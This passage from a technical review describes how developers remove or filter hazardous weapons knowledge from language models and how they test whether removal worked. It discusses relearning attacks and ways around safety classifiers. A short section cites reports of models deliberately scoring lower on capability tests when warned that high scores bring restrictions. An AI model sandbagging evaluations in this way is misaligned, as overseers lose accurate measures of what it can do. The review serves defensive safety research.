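Kim and colleagues measured the problem in their experiments on invented authors. Their method, CONFS, asks the target model about a person, asks follow-up questions based on the answers, and discards answers that change when it repeats a question. Even so, 54% of the items it collected were things the model had never learned. With two simpler methods, the shares were 68% and 91%. In a single test step, the set with the most such items did by far the most harm to facts the model was supposed to keep.

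CONFS still worked fairly well as forget data. With gradient ascent, the probability of answers the model was supposed to forget fell from 0.990 to 0.372, compared with 0.303 with the real data. The probability of answers it was supposed to keep fell to 0.621, compared with 0.331 with the real data. The check for changing answers needs no reference material, which would suit a defender who cannot hold any. But it tests only consistency, and a model can repeat the same false claim every time. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep such claims because the model would still give them to users. That makes sense for false claims about a person, but false weapons instructions could take up much of a forget set while the correct ones remain in the model.

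The facts in these two studies were also simpler than the knowledge needed to build a weapon. A procedure has an order, conditions and quantities, and a list of separate facts can miss how these fit together. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work.

### Keeping the outputs

A thorough collection of the model's outputs would be dangerous if it leaked, as any good forget set would be. The danger is greatest when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. If anyone can download the model, a leak matters less because an attacker could generate a similar collection themselves. BiForget, for example, took about five hours on one specialised chip to generate its Harry Potter data.

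A possible remedy is to generate, use and delete the text within a closed process, so that no lasting collection exists. Parts of the published methods are compatible with this. Yamashita and colleagues replace their triplets in every round, though to find surviving facts rather than for security, and they use the same longer descriptions for the whole run. Xie and colleagues build a dataset before training begins, and in the toxicity experiment it reached 89,497 examples.

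Several of the methods also send text outside the developer's systems. Xie and colleagues used an online service to score toxicity, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to organise the facts and write questions, and Liu, Dou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge harmful answers. Sending out text about insults or invented authors is acceptable, but sending out weapons knowledge would defeat the purpose of a closed process. BiForget comes closer to such a process, since it uses an outside model only for the prompt templates.

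The ethics statement in *From Domains to Instances* stresses that all the data is synthetic and warns against using unlearning to hide information of public interest, but it does not discuss how to store or delete the model's outputs. The paper also prints biosecurity jailbreak results in which, it says, models unlearned with other forget sets partly recall sensitive information.

A developer using subtraction methods would have to secure and delete hazardous model weights as well as the text. SKU trains a complete copy of the model on harmful answers, and Reveal-and-Release trains small modules on the unwanted outputs.

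## Filters trained without the dangerous documents

The methods described so far change a model that has already learned about a hazard. A developer training a new model can instead use data filtering to leave out the hazardous documents. The developer then has nothing to remove later and doesn't need a forget set, but still has to find the documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models mainly on about 410 million web documents, far more than people could read, so a program had to decide which ones to discard. Such a program, called a classifier, usually learns from documents labelled hazardous or harmless. A defender who cannot hold a forget set may be unable to hold labelled examples of the hazard either.

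A classifier needs less detail in its training examples than a removal method does, because it only has to detect whether a document concerns the hazard. Text without the most dangerous details may therefore be good enough, depending on how many mistakes the filter makes and what kind.

### Missed documents and wasted ones

Precision is the share of the removed documents that really are hazardous. Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes:

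$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}$$

Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A classifier scores each document, and the filter removes every document with a score above a threshold. The table shows invented results for two thresholds.

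| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 980 | 750 |
| Precision | 2% | 50% |
| Recall | 98% | 75% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 20 | 250 |
| Harmless documents lost | 49,020 | 750 |

The high threshold removes almost no harmless text but leaves 250 hazardous documents in the corpus, which may be enough for the model to learn from. The low threshold leaves only 20 but removes 49,020 harmless documents, most of which would come from subjects close to the hazard. If the corpus had 60,000 documents on virology and medicine, the filter could remove most of them.

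Recall is much harder to check than precision, which a developer can check by reading a sample of what the filter removed. With the low threshold, someone reading the remaining 950,000 documents at random would find about one missed hazardous document in every 47,500. Developers therefore measure recall on a separate labelled collection, which contains only the kinds of hazardous document they already have. If that collection and the training examples both lack documents about a group of pathogens, the filter could miss every document about that group and still score 98% recall.

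### Keywords, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues describe their two-stage filter in more detail than most developers do. For the first stage, they had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then go through the list again and keep the terms relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks, which saved compute.

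In the second stage, a classifier evaluates the documents that the keywords flagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 examples from three sources.

| Source of the label | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's own collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Machine rewrites of papers from those collections | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents judged by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |

The rewrites turned papers into lectures, exams and articles to keep the classifier from learning only the style of a scientific journal. Llama 3.3 70B applied the full written criteria to the web documents, but the paper includes only a redacted version of those criteria.

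Examples labeled from a written description therefore made up 30% of the training set but only about 10% of its hazardous examples. The remaining hazardous examples were papers that WMDP's experts had selected, or rewrites of those papers. This filter shows what a developer can do with good proxy data, but it is much weaker evidence of what a developer could do with a description alone.

The Llama labels also give a rough estimate of how much harmless text the keywords caught. Of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama judged, only about 11% met the criteria. If those documents were a fair sample, the keywords removed about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. On a labelled test collection, the keyword list had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, but about 36% of the documents in that collection were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web.

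The second stage can reduce this waste, depending on its threshold. The classifier gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and O'Brien and colleagues removed a document if any passage in it scored above just 0.0105. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, at which the two stages together removed 0.94% of the main training documents, compared with 8.42% for the keywords alone.

### What the filtered models knew

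O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. One model used unfiltered data, another used data filtered by keywords alone, and a third used the keyword filter for the web text and both stages of the filter for the final 50 billion tokens. They repeated some text in the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount. Running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

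The researchers tested the models on two versions of WMDP's biology questions. In the first, they left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the four options alone. In the second, they never presented the options together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each one as an answer. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of language and common sense.

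| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored at about chance when the answer options were hidden, but above chance when they were shown. With the options shown, the share of answers the models knew, corrected for guessing, fell from 24% to between 12% and 14%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models can still use general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain why their scores drop to about chance without the options. The filters reduced general ability only slightly, although the models were fairly weak to begin with. The team stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model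 passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and several public models of similar size score between 61% and 72%.

Filtering's main advantage over unlearning was that it made the missing biology harder to teach to the models afterwards. The researchers trained the models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, the rerouting method that Zou and colleagues developed. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Filtered models are more resistant because they have to learn the biology for the first time, rather than recover knowledge that was only suppressed.

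This resistance is large compared with earlier safeguards but modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the tokens the models were trained on, and the attacks took around 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more.

The experiment also used the same WMDP biology material for the questions that measured success, the text for the attack and most of the filter's hazardous examples. The filter may work less well on hazardous documents that don't resemble these papers, and the team did not measure its precision or recall on the actual training data. The corpus was in English, so the experiment did not test the filter on documents in other languages.

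### Hazardous information supplied in context

A filtered model can still read a hazardous document if a user pastes it into a question or lets the model search the web. To test how well filtered models use such text, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

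The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test mainly shows that filtered models can still find answers in text they are given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper doesn't need a model to repeat it. A model would be more useful to an attacker if it could combine several papers or notice that a published step was wrong, and the test did not measure either. Still, the limit is widely accepted. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences for models whose weights are public, but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because of this limit.

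The same limit can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give vetted scientists the filtered model along with a database of sensitive papers it can read from, and give the public the model without the database. It would then not need to run a second model for approved users.

O'Brien and colleagues also added their false rewrites of biology papers to the final stage of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the hazardous content with scrambled high-school biology. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but often raised the models' scores on the other tests. The team suspects that the documents made the models more familiar with the language of biology, and so better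 at picking likely answers, without giving them any coherent false beliefs. A defender without hazardous papers could not have used this method, because Claude produced the false versions by rewriting real ones.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and they gave harmful answers more readily when a prompt contained examples of such answers. The researchers' explanation is that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a willingness to insult people or obey harmful requests can develop without any particular document.

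### A filter built from written rules

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had no labelled documents to start from. Their main filter was a constitutional classifier. To build one, developers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes which content is allowed and forbidden. A language model then writes examples of both kinds, and a smaller model learns to tell them apart. The developers have to describe the hazard but do not have to collect real documents about it.

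Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier, including a list of names associated with weapons and a large model that read the rules and judged each document directly. Because they also lacked labelled documents for testing, they generated those too. They had a version of Claude that does not refuse requests answer WMDP questions, which gave them the harmful texts. The harmless texts were Claude's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is low if either one is low:

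$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The large model given the rules had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the smaller trained classifier scored 0.94. Running the large model on a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the classifier for the first pass and tried the large model as a second check on the text the classifier flagged.

The second check made the filter worse. A model trained on data that had passed through both steps did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the machine-written ones in their test. A developer who has only synthetic test documents might therefore choose the wrong filter. This team found the problem because it had the resources to train models on each version of the data and test them on WMDP.

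With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because it removed a third of the model's lead over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. This is encouraging for defenders who have only a description, because a filter built from written rules removed some hazardous knowledge without noticeable damage. But the unfiltered model knew the answers to only about 12% of the questions after correction for guessing, so there was little to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of it. Chen and colleagues do not state how much data they removed, and they leave tests of relearning to future work.

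### Filtering words instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents. If a long article on farming contains two sentences about an animal disease, a document filter must either discard the article or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

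They tried two ways of filtering. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. If $m_t$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t (1-m_t)\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading the ones before it. In the second, a blank marker also replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees it.

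Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used concept-level features from a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, keeping about 600 with medical labels. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered phrases as well as single terms. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which required little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

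The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest one, trained with medical tokens blanked out, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, that fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams but did no worse on subjects outside biology and medicine. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

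To test relearning, Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over circuit breaking. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so the size of the advantage probably depends heavily on the setting.

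The experiments on label errors matter most for defenders with poor labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold made up for some of this but also removed more harmless text. Larger models coped better with that loss because they learned the harmless subjects from what remained. A token classifier trained on rough labels, for which a language model marked whole sentences or documents as medical or not, was only slightly worse than one trained on labels from the features.

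Text about a weapon would be harder to filter than text about medicine. Medicine is common enough in ordinary text for an autoencoder to have hundreds of features for it, but Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a small model's autoencoder may lack the features needed for more difficult subjects. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data.

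### Giving the hazard its own part of the model

If some hazardous documents will always get past a filter, a developer can try to control where the model stores their content. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use a method called Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small set of weights for hazardous content and deletes them after training. When the model trains on a document labelled hazardous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on a document labelled harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Training on documents with uncertain labels can change any weight.

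The hope is that unlabelled hazardous documents will mostly change the reserved weights too, because those weights are already the ones that respond to the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it:

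$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The share that leaked into the rest of the model was also smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

The second experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled each article with one main subject, so articles labeled as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The model had 254 million weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much further training it took to restore the model's knowledge of biology to that of an unfiltered model.

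| Method | Tokens of biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after normal training | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Selective Gradient Masking matched the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Most of the resistance to relearning came simply from intervening during training, since even the simpler filter resisted relearning more than six times as long as RMU.

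The method suits a developer who has the hazardous documents but cannot label all of them. The model has to train on those documents, so a developer who is not allowed to hold them cannot use the method. Until someone deletes the reserved weights, the developer has a model that contains the hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a single training run could produce one model for the public and another for approved users.

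The unlabelled Spanish was also a random share of all the Spanish text, like the small samples of WMDP's forget set, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody has labelled an entire branch of a hazardous subject. Shilov and colleagues measured success by how well the models predicted text, because models this small cannot answer questions like those in WMDP.

### What developers say about their filters

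Outside research papers, developers publish few details. According to the model card for *gpt-oss*, a pair of models OpenAI released with public weights in August 2025, the company filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Halving a dataset would probably do little by itself, since in the bilingual experiment an ordinary filter lost much of its effect when it missed even a small share of the Spanish. OpenAI combined the reduction with its filters, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

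O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements from several leading companies and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), their co-author Stella Biderman calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about training data and cites competition and copyright as reasons.

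Some developers do not yet filter for specific hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to later training runs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), however, describes the choice of training data as a key way to make models safer, including against people who alter the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities. A developer could therefore remove every document about a hazard and still leave in other documents that contribute to the dangerous capability.

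### Classifiers that guard a running model

Developers more often use classifiers built from descriptions, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, to check what users ask and what a model answers. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a model guarded by Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every forbidden question. Rathi and Radford note that others have since found ways past classifiers of this kind that take few resources. Such classifiers stop answers from reaching the user but remove nothing from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

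Anthropic built a similar guard, a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about current events, but a second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concludes that such borderline conversations are hard to capture in synthetic data. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested filters on machine-written documents.

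### Withheld viruses in biological models

Some models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new proteins, but the same abilities could help someone alter a virus. Genetic sequences should be easier to filter than text because public databases record which organism each one comes from, so developers don't need to train a classifier to find the hazardous ones. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA, and its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

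Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether this worked. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how dangerous a virus is to its host. They first trained Evo 2 further on some of the withheld viruses, then tested it on related ones that were still missing. When the missing virus was another species from the same genus, the model needed less than an hour of training on one chip to predict its sequence about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. When a whole genus was missing, the model improved only somewhat in one family of viruses and not noticeably in another. An attacker would therefore need data on close relatives of a virus, but not on the virus itself.

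Some of the withheld knowledge seemed to be in Evo 2 even before further training. Wei and colleagues compared predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for a perfect ranking. Evo 2's predictions scored 0.034, and further training raised this to 0.164. But a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, scored 0.159 without any change to the weights. ESM 2, a protein model whose makers had not filtered out these viruses, scored similarly. Evo 2 may have learned general rules from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

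The probe results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's score was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. Much of the probe's success may therefore have come from the laboratory results used to fit it rather than from knowledge that survived the filter. ESM 2 differs from Evo 2 in many ways besides filtering, so an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 would have been a better comparison. The researchers' data on the danger a virus poses to its host covered only influenza A.

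The correlations are also low. A plain-language summary in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily today. The concern is that a more capable model filtered the same way might keep more of the dangerous capability.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered protein models of the same size, a comparison that the earlier Evo 2 work lacked. Its strictest filter removes all viral proteins and their homologues, which are proteins that share an ancestor with them. This takes away many of the close relatives from which a model could infer what viral proteins look like. The study reports that restoring the lost performance takes more resources as the models get larger, so at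 least for protein models, greater size has not made this kind of filter easier to undo.

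## Testing removal without the dangerous questions

After removing a hazard from a model, or filtering it out of the training data, a developer needs to know whether it worked. The direct test is to ask the model about the hazard and compare its answers with the correct ones. But a good set of questions and answers about a weapon is dangerous for the same reasons as a good forget set. A developer who cannot hold the material for removal may also be unable to hold it for testing, and would then need a substitute for both.

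The usual substitute is a proxy test such as WMDP. A low score is reassuring only if three things are true. Models that know more about the real hazard have to score higher on the test. The score has to be low because the knowledge is gone, not because something is blocking it. And losing the knowledge has to make the model less useful to someone trying to cause harm.

### Public questions and ordinary laboratory work

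Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. The argument about low scores is sensible for an ordinary model, since nothing in its training pushes the score down, but it is weaker for a model altered specifically to lower that score.

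Public questions also lose their value once most models can answer them. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) compare three Amazon models on five tests.

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
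| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite show no difference on WMDP biology. GPT-4 also scored 82% on it when Li and colleagues tested it in 2024. But Nova 2.0 Lite scored almost twice as high as Nova 1.0 Pro on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can troubleshoot complex virology experiments. Expert virologists average 22.1% on that test, even with internet access. Most removal experiments report only WMDP scores, so they don't show whether this troubleshooting ability survives.

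A defender can use ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench without holding hazardous material because both use ordinary laboratory procedures. Each of ProtocolQA's 108 questions contains a procedure with one deliberate error, and the model has to choose the correction. BioLP-Bench has 800 examples drawn from 11 procedures, and the model has to find and correct the mistake in its own words. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would have many failed experiments, so the ability to fix them would probably help more than the ability to recall a fact.

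These tasks are poor tests of removal, however, because fixing an ordinary experiment is a skill the model is supposed to keep. After a precise removal, the ProtocolQA score should not change, and a large fall would count as collateral loss. The tasks can show that a model is skilled enough to worry about, but not that a particular hazard is gone. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the hazard but has a similar problem. If a removal method lowered the score, the developer would not know how much of the loss was dangerous knowledge and how much was knowledge medical virologists need.

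### Private questions

A defender who can hold sensitive questions can keep them private, as the WMDP team did with 122 questions. Private questions can be closer to the hazard than public ones, and they are less likely to leak into a model's training data.

Amazon tested Nova Premier on a private set of 120 biology prompts. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, report that an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, chose the prompts and excluded any that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each response without seeing the others' scores. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly avoided another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly. Those answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's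 threshold for biological threats.

A multiple-choice score would have hidden the gap between accuracy and completeness. But refusals still get in the way of measuring knowledge. The model gave no full answer to about a third of the prompts, and its scores on the others can't show what it knew about the ones it didn't fully answer. To find out whether a removal worked, a developer would have to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

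Outsiders also have to trust that the private questions were good. Li and colleagues created a public benchmark partly because they thought companies' private tests covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score did not show that a model was safe more generally. Other researchers also could not use those tests to compare removal methods.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's data

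A government body may be able to hold questions that a company can't, including classified ones. The test is still hard to run, because the government will not want to show the company its questions and the company will not want to hand over its model's weights. A company that saw the questions might also train on them, on purpose or by accident, or adjust a removal method until the model failed those particular questions.

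Most proposals for outside testing address only the company's side of this problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that several let the company see the whole test, and that one requires the company to approve all of the tester's code.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to protect both sides. In one, a third party that both sides trust receives the model and the questions and runs the test. The other uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the questions, both with the enclave's key. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the results.

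The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the institute supplied the test code and a set of biology questions, Anthropic supplied the model, and the test took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave. The rehearsal used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and questions from a public dataset called CAMEL Biology, so neither side had secrets to protect. The trial showed that the procedure could work but did not measure any dangerous capability.

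A later pilot, reported in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), used material that was actually confidential. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on private prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Google did not see the prompts, and the testers did not see the weights or the code that runs the model. The enclave ran on a single type of specialised chip in Google's own cloud, so keeping the prompts secret from Google depended on the chip's encryption and the software around it.

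Secure testing would suit a developer who wants to check a removal, because the developer needs only the score. But it solves just part of the data problem, because someone still has to write the dangerous questions, hold them lawfully and keep them safe. Written explanations are also harder to grade. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers inside the enclave, but if experts have to judge explanations, they need access to text that may be hazardous.

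### Right answers without knowledge

A model can sometimes choose the right option without knowledge of the subject, so even a score corrected for guessing can overstate its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, or 28% after the correction.

The researchers then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models chose correctly 55%, 51% and 50% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each model's successes had been independent of the others', all three would have been right on only about 179:

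$$0.547\times0.514\times0.501\times1{,}273\approx179$$

The models must therefore have been responding to many of the same clues. Some may have been faults in the writing, such as one option being more detailed than the rest. But a model that knows biology could also recognise the only true statement among four, so the models probably answered some of the 405 questions from knowledge. One of the three models had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its result.

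O'Brien and colleagues used two revised tests on their filtered models that limit these shortcuts. The first drops the 405 questions, leaving 868. The second hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. It has 1,076 questions, because it leaves out 197 that made no sense without the other options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the original questions and 46.3% with the options hidden, so the share of answers it seemed to have learned fell from 63% to 28%. Hiding the options can also lead to an underestimate, since a model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the expert's wording of it. The two scores are therefore better treated as a rough range than the second as a correction of the first.

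A filtered model could also score low because it is unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, since the filter might have removed exam questions along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that their keyword filter flagged. The unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

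These shortcuts are another reason a model that lacks the knowledge may score above 25%. The filtered models scored about 40% on the original questions, partly because they answered about half of the 405 shortcut questions correctly. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison is rough, but the lower score suggests that RMU disrupted the model's handling of the whole question.

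### Low scores from models that still have the knowledge

Linear probes on RMU models scored near chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. They also acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

Further training by Li and colleagues supports the less favourable view. They applied the first version of their removal method to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B. They then trained the resulting model on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss levelled off, and its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered. Some of the recovery could have been new learning, but the forget set consisted of GitHub passages that were not written to answer the questions, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the method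 does not reduce the risk from models with public weights. A company that keeps its weights private faces less risk, because it can run the removal as the last step before people use the model.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that even loosely related public text can restore removed knowledge.

The probes may have missed the knowledge because each one detects only a simple pattern in a single layer's activations. If a removal method scrambles those activations, the probe detects nothing, even if later layers could still use the knowledge once further training undoes the scrambling.

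A model may also score low because it responds differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now often distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests when they were told that high scores would lead to restrictions. One such test includes questions about dangerous capabilities and a warning that doing well may lead to unlearning. A model that deliberately underperformed would look just like one whose knowledge had been removed.

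### Two models at chance

Suppose two models score 25% on a proxy test with the options hidden. One was trained on filtered data and never learned the subject. The other learned it before a removal method suppressed that knowledge. The developer wants to publish the weights of one model but has only their scores to compare them.

More questions of the same kind would not help, because both models would fail those too. The table shows the results to expect from published types of test.

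| Test | Knowledge absent | Knowledge suppressed | Material needed besides proxy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Near chance | May beat chance | None |
| Automated search for a prompt that restores answers | Little change | Score may rise | None |
| Further training on unrelated text | Little change | Score may rise | Ordinary text |
| Further training on the subject | Slow rise | Fast rise | Proxy documents |
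| Training on some facts, then testing others | Little change | Score rises on the untrained facts | A list of separate facts |

A probe that finds the answers would show that the knowledge is still in the model, but finding nothing would not prove it is gone, as the RMU results show. Searching for prompts is more revealing. Pal and colleagues recovered well over half of the lost biology score this way. Li and colleagues' search recovered nothing, but it covered only one question per subject.

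Further training on unrelated text may be the most useful test for a defender without hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues did something close to this when they trained their models on Wikipedia, which restored the biology scores of circuit-broken models but not of filtered ones. Wikipedia is safe to hold and would not have taught either model much expert virology. If a model's score rises after such training, the knowledge was almost certainly still there; otherwise, the knowledge may be gone or the suppression may be harder to undo.

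Training on the subject itself is harder to interpret because both models will eventually learn it. The developer has to judge whether the score is rising too quickly for a model learning the material for the first time. That requires a similar model known to lack the knowledge, which few developers have. O'Brien and colleagues have released a set of models that researchers can use for comparison, but they have only 6.9 billion weights.

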